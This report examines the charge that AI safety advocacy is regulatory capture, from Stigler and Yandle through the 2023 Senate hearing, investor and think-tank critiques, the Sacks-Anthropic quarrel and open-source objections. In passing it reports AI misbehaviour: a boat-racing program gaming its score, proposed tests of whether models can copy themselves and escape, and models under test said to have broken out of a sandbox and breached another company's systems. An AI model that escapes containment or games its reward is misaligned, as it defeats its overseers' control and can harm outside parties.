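# The regulatory-capture charge against AI safety advocacy

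## What regulatory capture means, and the 2023 Senate hearing that started the dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. The idea comes from the economics of the 1970s, and since 2023 it has been central to a dispute about artificial intelligence. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful AI models. Critics replied that such proposals, and the warnings of danger behind them, serve the companies already leading the field. Critics also direct the charge at safety advocates, the people and organizations that press for rules against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, whether or not they work for a developer. Investors, open-source programmers and scholars of AI ethics have all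 made the charge, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### From Stigler to the modern definition

Accounts of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, an article by the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971). It treated regulation as something that industries demand and the political process supplies, whereas the older view was that the state regulates to correct market failures, for everyone's benefit. Because the state can tax, pay, forbid and compel, it can help or harm any industry. An industry may ask it for subsidies, fixed prices, restraints on substitute products, or control over the entry of rivals. Control over entry matters most for AI. If the law requires an expensive licence, a large firm that already holds one loses little, while its would-be competitors may never start. Small groups can win such favours because each member has much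 to gain, while each consumer loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that readers now identify his article with the phrase "regulatory capture", which appears nowhere in it.

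Stigler's words "as a rule" now look too strong. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an economics magazine, lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses and cites that sentence as the main example. Another essay, in ProMarket (2021), argues more specifically that industries have opposed new regulation too often for anyone to believe that they generally sought it, and that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins. That gap matters for AI because the United States had no AI regulator and no licensing law in May 2023. The argument was therefore about creating regulation, where Stigler's theory gives the least guidance. One cannot infer from the theory alone that a company asking for a rule is seeking protection.

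Bruce Yandle, an economist and former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, supplied the other half of the vocabulary. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he observed that people often want the protection regulation can give them, not relief from it. His title comes from American laws against the sale of alcohol, including bans on Sunday sales. According to a book review from the Independent Institute, Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol evil, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, earned more because of them. The Baptists supply a reason that a politician can repeat in public. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that a carefully built regulation can serve all kinds of anticompetitive ends while citizens believe that it exists only for their good. He later called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory"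 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. People who apply the theory to AI sometimes forget that the Baptists in it are sincere. The theory also does not show whether the law is a bad one.

Later scholars widened the idea to cover more than barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on work by Ernesto Dal Bó and Daniel Carpenter to define capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad rule that legislators write with no help from companies is a policy failure, not capture. Nor is it capture if companies persuade legislators to adopt a good rule, or lobby hard without success. Wei and colleagues also regard some industry participation as desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that the companies have.

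The public interest is hard to define because people disagree about what it requires. Wei and colleagues identified 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews with policy experts. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within years would consider an expensive licence worth paying for as protection, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see only the expense. They could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture had occurred.

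### Three forms of the charge, and three claims inside it

The charge against AI safety advocacy comes in three forms, which differ in what the companies are supposed to get. In capture by entry barrier, established firms, or incumbents, obtain rules whose costs keep competitors out. In AI, the incumbents are the developers of the most capable models. This is the form Stigler described, and Wei and colleagues find that most commentators on AI have it in mind. In capture by weak rules, firms obtain rules that bind them little, or no rules at all. Evidence for one of these two forms is often evidence against the other. For example, a company that spends money to defeat a licensing bill is unlikely to be using that bill to shut out its rivals.

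Agenda capture, in which firms steer which harms policymakers discuss and so which they regulate, is harder to identify. Wei and colleagues class agenda-setting as a channel of influence, not an outcome, and by their definition it amounts to capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is good evidence about whom the senators heard, but weaker evidence about what they came to believe, and weaker still about any rule, since a hearing is several steps short of a law.

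People in this dispute also tend to make three claims together: that the advocates have selfish motives, that the rule would help incumbents, and that the companies wrote it. Variations on Yandle's Sunday ban show that each can be true without the other two. Suppose a bootlegger funds the campaign out of greed, but ministers draft the law and a zealous sheriff then shuts down the illegal sellers too. The motive was selfish, but the bootlegger neither wrote the law nor gained by it. If the ministers do everything without the bootleggers' help, the bootleggers' Sunday sales still rise. If a saloon-keeper drafts the ban out of religious conviction and loses a day's takings every week, the trade wrote the rule with no selfish motive and no gain.

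Motive is irrelevant under the two-part definition, so even a sincere executive can bring about capture. Help to incumbents is relevant but not sufficient, because a rule that raises established firms' profits may still leave the public better off if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm from reduced competition. Authorship is evidence of influence, though a company can influence a rule without drafting any of it. Since 2023, much of the argument has used evidence for one of these claims to draw a conclusion about another.

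### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model. He had dined with more than 60 members of the House the evening before, according to the Washington Examiner (2023). He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of AI's reliability.

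Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) gives the hearing's written statements and a transcript. In his statement, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability threshold, with the models tested inside and outside the company before release and the results published. Under registration, a developer tells the government what it is doing, while licensing makes it wait for an answer. Under questioning, Altman favoured licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a permit, and proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed that this should clearly be among its powers.

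Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards. Kennedy asked whether Altman would run such an agency, and Altman said he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that his pay covered his health insurance and that he held no equity in OpenAI. That answer bears on his motives, but not on how the licence would affect OpenAI's competitors.

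Altman was more careful about the scope of licensing than many later accounts suggest. When Senator Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he told her that he wanted one for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms grew more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability and gave two impromptu examples: a model that can manipulate what people believe or do, and a model that can help someone create new biological agents.

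Altman wanted lighter rules for developers below the licensing threshold. He said the law should not stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source work, in which developers release models for others to run and modify. He repeated the point to Senator Peter Welch, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that one danger of regulation was a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not. He added that small developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm. Taken at face value, he was asking for a rule that would bind his own company first. But the exemption would cover a company only while it stayed small, and a start-up that set out to match OpenAI would have to cross the same threshold and apply for the same licence.

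The senators were mostly receptive and somewhat surprised. Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep pace with the technology and absolutely needed an agency. IBM's Montgomery was more resistant. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions or elections, and not for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she did not think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later granted to Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a specialized body. The two companies that testified therefore asked for different things, which is a difficulty for any version of the charge that treats the industry as a single actor with one plan.

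Booker, the senator most troubled by concentration, called it terrifying how few companies controlled so much. Altman conceded that only a small number of firms would have the resources to train the most advanced models. He saw this as a danger but also an advantage, because authorities would have fewer developers to watch. A critic could read that answer as an incumbent's reasoning. But ten laboratories are easier to inspect than a thousand, and a regulator with no stake in OpenAI might say the same.

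Three people at the hearing, including two senators, raised the concern about capture themselves. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. He proposed letting injured people sue the developers instead. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, warned that rules can help big companies get bigger and shut out competition. He was just as worried about weak agencies, and told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" a new agency that lacks money and scientific expertise.

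The most quoted warning came from Marcus, who named regulatory capture when Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. He said lawmakers might appear to act while nothing really happened, which he likened to greenwashing, and the burden would "keep out the little players" because only the big ones could bear it. His answer combined two forms of the charge, weak rules and a barrier to entry. The same rule can do both if it demands so much paperwork that small firms give up and so little substance that large ones carry on as before. Marcus did not treat this danger as a reason against regulation. He had just endorsed the agency, and he wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on drug approval, and a power to recall products afterwards.

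In an essay a few weeks later, Marcus separated the question of Altman's sincerity from the risk of regulatory capture more clearly than most of those who have since cited him. Having sat three feet from Altman at the hearing, he thought Altman was at least partly sincere and the proposal was more than a ploy against small competitors. But he argued that Altman's sincerity did not matter because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, could, as he understood it, do as it pleased with the company's models, whatever Altman feared. He worried about governments "making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity", and thought this likely if the large companies wrote the rules without scientists, ethicists and civil society. He again called for more regulation, including government approval for any AI that a company deploys at large scale.

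Critics outside the hearing objected at once. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the Washington Examiner that a new agency would be extremely costly for start-ups, which might lack the time and cash for the legal process. He added that licences could severely limit open-source developers, who were catching up with OpenAI and Google. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, objected that no single regulator could understand every industry that uses AI. The same report took Altman's licences to cover ChatGPT as it then stood, which is inconsistent with his answer to Hirono. On the day of the hearing, the libertarian magazine Reason published *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. The article noted Marcus's warning but mainly complained that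 AI would be over-regulated, as medicines and nuclear power had been. It said that under the drug regulator a new medicine takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient, and that nuclear licensing had regulated that industry "to near death". Over-regulation of this kind would hurt OpenAI along with everyone else, so only Mittelsteadt's objection, which concerns who can afford to comply, is a charge of capture by entry barrier.

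### Monitoring, permission and centralizing measures

The proposals at the hearing differed in the powers they would give an authority, or the companies themselves, over developers. How an incumbent could profit from a proposal depends on those powers, but Altman's critics and defenders often argue over "regulation" as though it were one thing.

A monitoring measure requires companies to disclose, report, keep records or admit inspectors, but they need no permission to build or release anything. Blumenthal proposed such measures in his opening remarks, asking that companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. A permission measure means that an authority must approve, or may block, the training or release of a model. Altman's licence is the main example. A centralizing measure reduces the number of independent developers at the frontier or lets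 them agree on how fast to move. Hawley raised one when he asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus said he had signed it mainly to draw attention to the problem. Altman thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach, and Booker predicted that nobody would stop.

A small change of wording can turn one kind of proposal into another. An audit is a monitoring measure if the company only has to publish the results, but it becomes a permission measure if a model has to pass it before release, which is how Altman described his tests to Kennedy. The rest of this report sorts proposals by what they would require in practice, whatever their sponsors call them. A regulator can keep a rival out by refusing or delaying a licence, and an agreed pause can protect a leader's position without any agency. A duty to report can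 do neither directly, so a critic who calls it an entry barrier has to show that the cost of compliance alone would deter a newcomer.

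## Investors and free-market economists: safety rules as a barrier to entry

Venture capitalists profit when the young companies they invest in grow. Several have argued forcefully that safety rules will create a barrier to entry that protects OpenAI, Google and the other leading developers from competition, whatever the rules' sponsors intend. Free-market policy groups make much the same argument in more measured language.

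### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman's testimony. He described the public discussion of AI as a moral panic that various people were already using to demand new laws. He sorted these people into Yandle's two groups, but modelled them on national Prohibition in the 1920s rather than the Sunday bans. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence, writing "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software.

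Andreessen wrote that "the problem with the Bootleggers is that they win". His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". In his account, the big banks took over the law for their own ends and are now much larger than in 2008. He added that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". This is the most persuasive part of his case, because even someone who fears AI can accept that a law meant to address a real danger may do more for the incumbents than for safety.

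Dodd-Frank is weaker support than he supposed. The banks grew after the law passed, but they might have grown as much without it. The law could also have made large banks safer while leaving them large, which would have given the reformers part of what they wanted.

Andreessen also stretched the term "bootlegger". He first wrote that a cynic would apply it to critics whom universities, think tanks and activist groups pay to attack AI. Later in the essay he made the accusation himself, saying that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". In hostile notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs followed one of the links behind this claim and found Stanford researchers who had reported on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. More fundamentally, a university researcher, unlike a bootlegger, has no competitors for the law to remove. She may benefit from public alarm, which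 attracts grants, but that is no reason to expect her to favour rules that keep start-ups out.

Andreessen said that impugning people's motives was not enough, and he also addressed their arguments. He thought it a category error to suppose that AI might decide to kill people, because AI is code that people own and control, and he complained that those who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. He accepted that AI would help criminals and terrorists, but argued that existing law already forbids their crimes and that defenders can use AI too. He therefore proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, without government protection for either and with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

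The charge of capture cannot by itself justify this whole plan. If the danger is real, fear of capture is a reason to write rules that bind only the largest developers, or to keep the companies out of the drafting. It justifies having no rules only if one also believes that the danger is negligible, or that any rule Congress could pass would be worse than none.

### Gurley's cases from other industries

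Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark, relied more on cases. In September 2023 he gave a talk in Los Angeles called "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. According to *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023), Gurley had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!"

Gurley's first example was Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, whose equipment could cover a city in Wi-Fi from its telephone poles. Hundreds of mayors hoped to offer the service free. When Philadelphia tried, Verizon and Comcast lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills to protect their business, and similar rules spread to other states. According to *The Reason Silicon Valley's So Successful*, The 19th Hole's newsletter account of the talk, Gurley looked for help and learned that a member of Congress would come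 to California to meet him if at least five people attended and each brought a cheque for $5,000.

He then turned to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to promote competition. According to TubeGraph's summary of the talk, the four largest telecoms companies raised their market share from 48% in 1996 to 85% a few years later. Telecoms equipment fell from 15% of venture investment to below 1% within ten years.

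The other two cases came from medicine. The federal government paid doctors $44,000 to adopt electronic records and another $17,000 once they proved they were using them. According to The 19th Hole, Gurley said the features the law required were more or less those that Epic Systems, the largest supplier to hospitals, already sold. Epic's chief executive had been the only company employee on the government's advisory council. During the Covid pandemic, European authorities approved over 90 of the more than 120 rapid-test suppliers they evaluated, and some tests in Germany cost less than $4. The United States approved three suppliers, whose kits sold for $23.99. The official who oversaw the American approvals had previously worked for two of those suppliers.

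These cases differ widely in how much they bear on AI licensing. The Tropos case has bootleggers but no Baptists, since nobody thought municipal Wi-Fi immoral or dangerous. The 1996 Act failed to open a market, and Gurley's investment figures span the 2000 crash in technology shares, which would have hurt telecoms start-ups under any law. Epic is a closer parallel, because if Congress required models to pass safety tests before release, companies that already had models would be well placed to suggest tests that their own products pass.

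The Covid tests are the closest comparison, because a company needed approval before it could sell them. But European authorities required approval too. To the extent that regulation explains the difference in price, the cause was how many suppliers each authority approved, so the case is stronger evidence against slow or biased regulators than against requiring approval.

Gurley chose cases that illustrate his thesis. Testing it would also require counting the cases where regulation cost large companies money. He did cite Morgan Stanley research, which found that landmark regulation in the United States tends to improve returns for the largest firms. That is better evidence than anecdotes, but higher returns for large firms do not by themselves show that the public lost.

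On AI, he said that the leading companies were telling the government bad things about open-source models "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Mollman pairs this with a March 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about why the company no longer published its models. Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The remark is good evidence of mixed motives, but it concerns OpenAI's handling of its own models, not the laws it wanted for other people's.

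The entrepreneur Steve Blank agreed with Gurley's diagnosis but not his advice. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, Blank (2023) recalled that AT&T argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and that the government agreed and protected it for 63 years. He suspected that the AI incumbents had gone to Congress to lock in their lead in the same way. But he thought start-ups should learn to deal with Washington rather than hope it stays away. Uber, on whose board Gurley had sat, overcame local taxi licensing and then built a strong position of its own, so licensing does not always keep newcomers out. However, a taxi company can start operating and fight the regulator afterwards, while a developer that needs a licence before it may train a model would have no product to offer during that fight.

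### The think-tank case against licensing

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, attacked Altman's proposal the week he made it. Altman had offered to exempt small developers. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, the group argued that this exemption would give start-ups a reason to stay below the law's size limit, because growing past it would bring compliance costs.

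The group's other objections have less to do with capture. It feared that officials could use licences to punish opinions they disliked, and asked whether a conservative search engine would get one for its chatbot. It also noted that four federal agencies had just promised to enforce existing laws against companies that use AI. If those laws are enough, a licence adds cost and no protection. But laws against fraud and discrimination mostly punish people after the harm is done, which is little use if the harm is a catastrophe.

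Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, in an article for the economics website Econlib, argued that OpenAI has to offer its investors a return, which it can earn by improving ChatGPT or by having the government reduce the number of its competitors. They traced this need to 2019, when the company, until then a nonprofit, adopted a structure that allowed investors a capped profit because it needed money for staff and for tens of thousands of chips at about $40,000 each. They called the licences and tests Altman proposed "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". They accepted some advantages of size, such as OpenAI's head start in research and its deal to put ChatGPT into Apple's products. These might restrict competition for a while, but in their view both create value over time, whereas capture destroys it.

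Crombie and Nicastro also claimed that the cost of capital makes entry difficult and that capture makes it "virtually impossible". They did not estimate what a licence would cost. At their price, 20,000 chips come to $800 million, so legal fees and paperwork would probably matter little at the frontier. A company that can raise that much has more to fear from being refused a licence or waiting a long time for one.

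The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most careful version of the argument. It grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture, but argues that capture can happen without their seeking it. Advocates meet lawmakers repeatedly, and because lawmakers know little about a new technology, the advocates' view of the danger narrows the options lawmakers consider. Companies then supply the technical detail, including the legal categories that decide which developers bear the cost. Large companies have already paid to organize politically, while the entrepreneurs who would have entered the market later have no lobbyists and may not yet know they would start a company.

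R Street also tries to explain why AI companies would want protection. Leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure may turn to the state to hold back their rivals. They may also want to head off harsher rules that legislators might otherwise write. R Street thinks the first motive is stronger, but cites no record of the companies' lobbying as evidence. The difference matters because a company with the second motive would try to weaken the rules, and weak rules keep out few rivals.

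R Street recommends private governance in place of public regulation. Insurers, voluntary standards bodies and commercial certifiers would compete to vouch for AI systems, and a certifier that vouched for bad ones would lose its reputation and then its customers. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a precedent, but before 2008 those agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many that later failed. Private evaluators can depend on an industry at least as much as public regulators do. Insurers are a better example because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale safety advocates fear.

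### The argument in four steps

The investors and the think tanks differ in tone and in what they would do instead, but their common argument is roughly this:

1. Incumbents gain from rules that raise the cost of entry, since they can bear the cost more easily than newcomers can.
2. Fear of what AI may do creates a political demand for rules.
3. Incumbents have expertise that lawmakers need in order to write the rules, and so can shape them.
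4. Therefore the rules will favour incumbents.

The first three steps are empirical claims, and the fourth is a prediction. Step 2 is the easiest to confirm. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year, and cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. Much of that worry concerns jobs and other ordinary harms, so warnings of catastrophe can't explain all of it. Step 3 also has good support. Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need the companies' knowledge, and Leach found that people from the industry dominated the Senate's hearings. Step 1 is true only of some rules. A flat cost burdens the smallest firms most, but a duty that begins only at a very high threshold applies to almost no one but the incumbents.

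Even if all three steps are true, the prediction does not follow, because incumbents who can shape a rule may use their influence to weaken or defeat it. They may also want different things, as OpenAI and IBM did before the Senate, and other groups lobby too. The argument therefore also has to show that incumbents will use their influence to create barriers to entry, which only their lobbying record can establish. Even if the prediction came true, that would not be enough to prove capture, since the public might still be better off. Andreessen rejects that possibility by denying that AI poses the danger. R Street does not deny the danger outright, and relies on private governance to deal with whatever danger there is.

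### Sacks, Clark and the California law

By October 2025 the charge was also coming from the White House. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made it against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and in particular against Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy. Sacks was a venture capitalist and a host of the podcast at whose summit Gurley had spoken.

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), published on 13 October, is a speech Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid", mainly because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and because AI tools had begun to write parts of the software that would produce their successors. To illustrate the first reason, he described a 2016 program that steered a boat in a video game. Instead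 of finishing the race, it drove in circles and repeatedly set the boat on fire, because that scored more points.

Clark's requests were mild by comparison. He urged the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want. He also wanted the companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders. The duties he proposed are monitoring measures, and he did not mention licences. But he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis would surely come. A suspicious reader could take this statement by a company's head of policy as step 2 of the capture argument.

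Sacks answered the next day on X. As Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

The quarrel stemmed from a California law, Senate Bill 53, which requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects employees who report problems. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it two weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but backed the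 state law because Congress was slow. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's formal answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, he said the bill affects only companies with revenue above $500 million.

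A threshold anywhere near that level spares almost every start-up, so Senate Bill 53 is a poor example of the damage Sacks complained of. It is also hard to see how support for one bill could make Anthropic principally responsible for a wave of state legislation. Sacks could argue more plausibly that each state that passes a law makes it easier for the next to pass a different one, and that small companies are less able than large ones to afford to follow fifty sets of rules. On this view, Anthropic helped start a process that will eventually hurt start-ups, even if the California law did not. But this is another prediction, and it cannot be confirmed from the text of that law.

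Anthropic's isolation also counts against the charge, because if the law protected incumbents as a group, more of them would probably have supported it. Sacks's later version avoids this problem. By August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he was saying that Anthropic sought strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. He would then have to explain why Google, which has far more money and lawyers, could not comply as easily.

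Not all investors agree with Sacks. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, had defended Anthropic. Two years earlier, Hoffman and Andreessen both signed a statement in support of Llama 2, a model that Meta released for others to use and modify. An investor can evidently support open models without sharing Sacks's view of Anthropic.

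### The critics' own interests

The critics have money at stake too. Andreessen ended his essay by praising the engineers who build AI and writing that he and his firm were "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". Venture firms own shares in start-ups that compete with the leading developers, build on open models or release such models. A licensing requirement that delayed those companies, or took open models off the market, would cost their investors a great deal. Mollman pointed out this financial interest in Gurley's case, and the point also applies to Sacks as a venture capitalist. One of the two Econlib writers had also co-founded a company.

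The think tanks have no such obvious stake. They opposed regulation long before chatbots were a concern, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. Yandle's model fits the opponents of AI regulation about as well as it fits the supporters, because the think tanks supply a principled argument, the investors stand to profit, and both want the same bills to fail.

These financial interests don't refute the argument. Whether the United States approved three suppliers of Covid tests or ninety does not depend on who brings it up, and an investor who would lose money from a bad rule has good reason to notice that it is bad. Likewise, Anthropic's warnings are not false just because it might profit from regulation. Interest matters when we have to take someone's word for something, such as their sincerity or their choice of cases. It is equally a reason to look for the cases Gurley left out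 and to have outsiders test what Anthropic reports about its models.

Andreessen advised readers to discount what AI safety experts say because they are paid to say it, but he did not apply this standard evenly. If readers did, they would also have to discount his essay and rely on people with no stake in AI, many of whom know little about it.

Investors can also cause regulatory capture. The venture capital industry has considerable influence on policymakers, and in 2025 a venture capitalist was a White House adviser. If the industry's influence defeated state laws that the public needed, that would be regulatory capture in the form of weak rules. Whether the public needed those laws depends on how dangerous the technology is, which Clark and Sacks disagreed about.

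## Open-source developers: licensing as a threat to open models

A start-up could respond to a licensing law by hiring lawyers, applying and waiting, but the law could stop developers of open-weight models from publishing them at all. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights and served the model to customers itself, so it could watch for abuse, ban a user, correct the model or switch it off. A developer who has published weights cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or answer for what others turn them into. If the law required any of these things, OpenAI could comply at some expense, but the open developer could comply only by not publishing.

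A separate objection is that open projects tend to be short of money. A European draft of May 2023 would have required a model's creator to give regulators details of its training, abilities and safeguards. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, critics feared that the sponsors of open models could not afford the paperwork. Legislators can address that with simpler forms or a subsidy, but neither would help a developer legally required to withdraw a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

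### The case against licensing in 2023

Within a month of the hearing, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) replied to Altman's proposal in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued against "non-proliferation", under which only licensed companies could build the most capable models. They thought governments could not enforce it because people with bad intentions would train models without a licence. Officials would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and do so more closely each year as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had taken 384 chips and 60 days, which they estimated at under $1 million. (The hourly prices they quote imply between $0.8 million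 and $2.3 million, though they note that bulk buyers pay less.) They allowed that licensing only the largest models might be more practical, but thought it would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving a few companies in charge of it. If thousands of products run on one model, they share its security flaws. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. They wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", and that if it succeeded, companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They conceded that open-source AI has risks and needs guardrails, which they left for a later essay.

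These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a licence that nobody can enforce will not keep competitors out. Both could hold if honest developers obeyed the law and criminals did not. But criminals would probably find the law hardest to evade for the most expensive models, since they could not easily rent tens of thousands of chips in secret. A licence might therefore stop both honest developers and criminals for the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allow. Whether those years are worth the loss of competition depends on what people could do in that time to prepare.

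Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches programmers machine learning. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he criticized the European Parliament's version of the EU's AI Act and a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority that could punish violations or license the release, and potentially the development, of such models.

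Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee what people will do with it, just as nobody can guarantee that the buyer of a pen will not write a blackmail letter. He argued that a company can therefore guarantee safety only by keeping the model and selling access through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. An open developer could never give the same assurances, even with the same data and methods as an approved closed model, because anyone could retrain the released model.

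He then considered two futures. If AI stops improving, licensing might lead to "some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable product space", which he called a shame that we can live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few companies with full access to it could become more powerful than any state. Others would bribe, blackmail or steal to get the weights, and a licensing board would decide who could compete. Andreessen rejected regulation by dismissing the danger of AI, but Howard's argument gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to be. That argument assumes the companies would keep unrestricted use of their own models. A law could also limit what they do internally, though this would be harder to enforce than a limit on what they publish.

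Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. He favoured labels, like nutrition labels, that describe how a model was built, and a duty to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with advance audits in some cases. Most of these are monitoring measures. He justified the line between use and development by saying that models "cannot cause harm without being used", so developing one cannot be harmful. That is hard to maintain after July 2026, when, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. If Howard replied that testing a model is a way of using it, a law on use would have to cover work inside the laboratory before release, which is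 much of what the white paper proposed.

That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge more personal. In a post on X, he named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and said they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted by Futurism. According to DailyAI, which dates the post to 29 October, he also told Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of his oldest colleagues and fellow Turing Award winners, that they were "giving ammunition" to lobbyists for a ban on open AI research. He predicted that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". His account again fits Yandle's model, with the three executives as bootleggers and Hinton and Bengio as Baptists.

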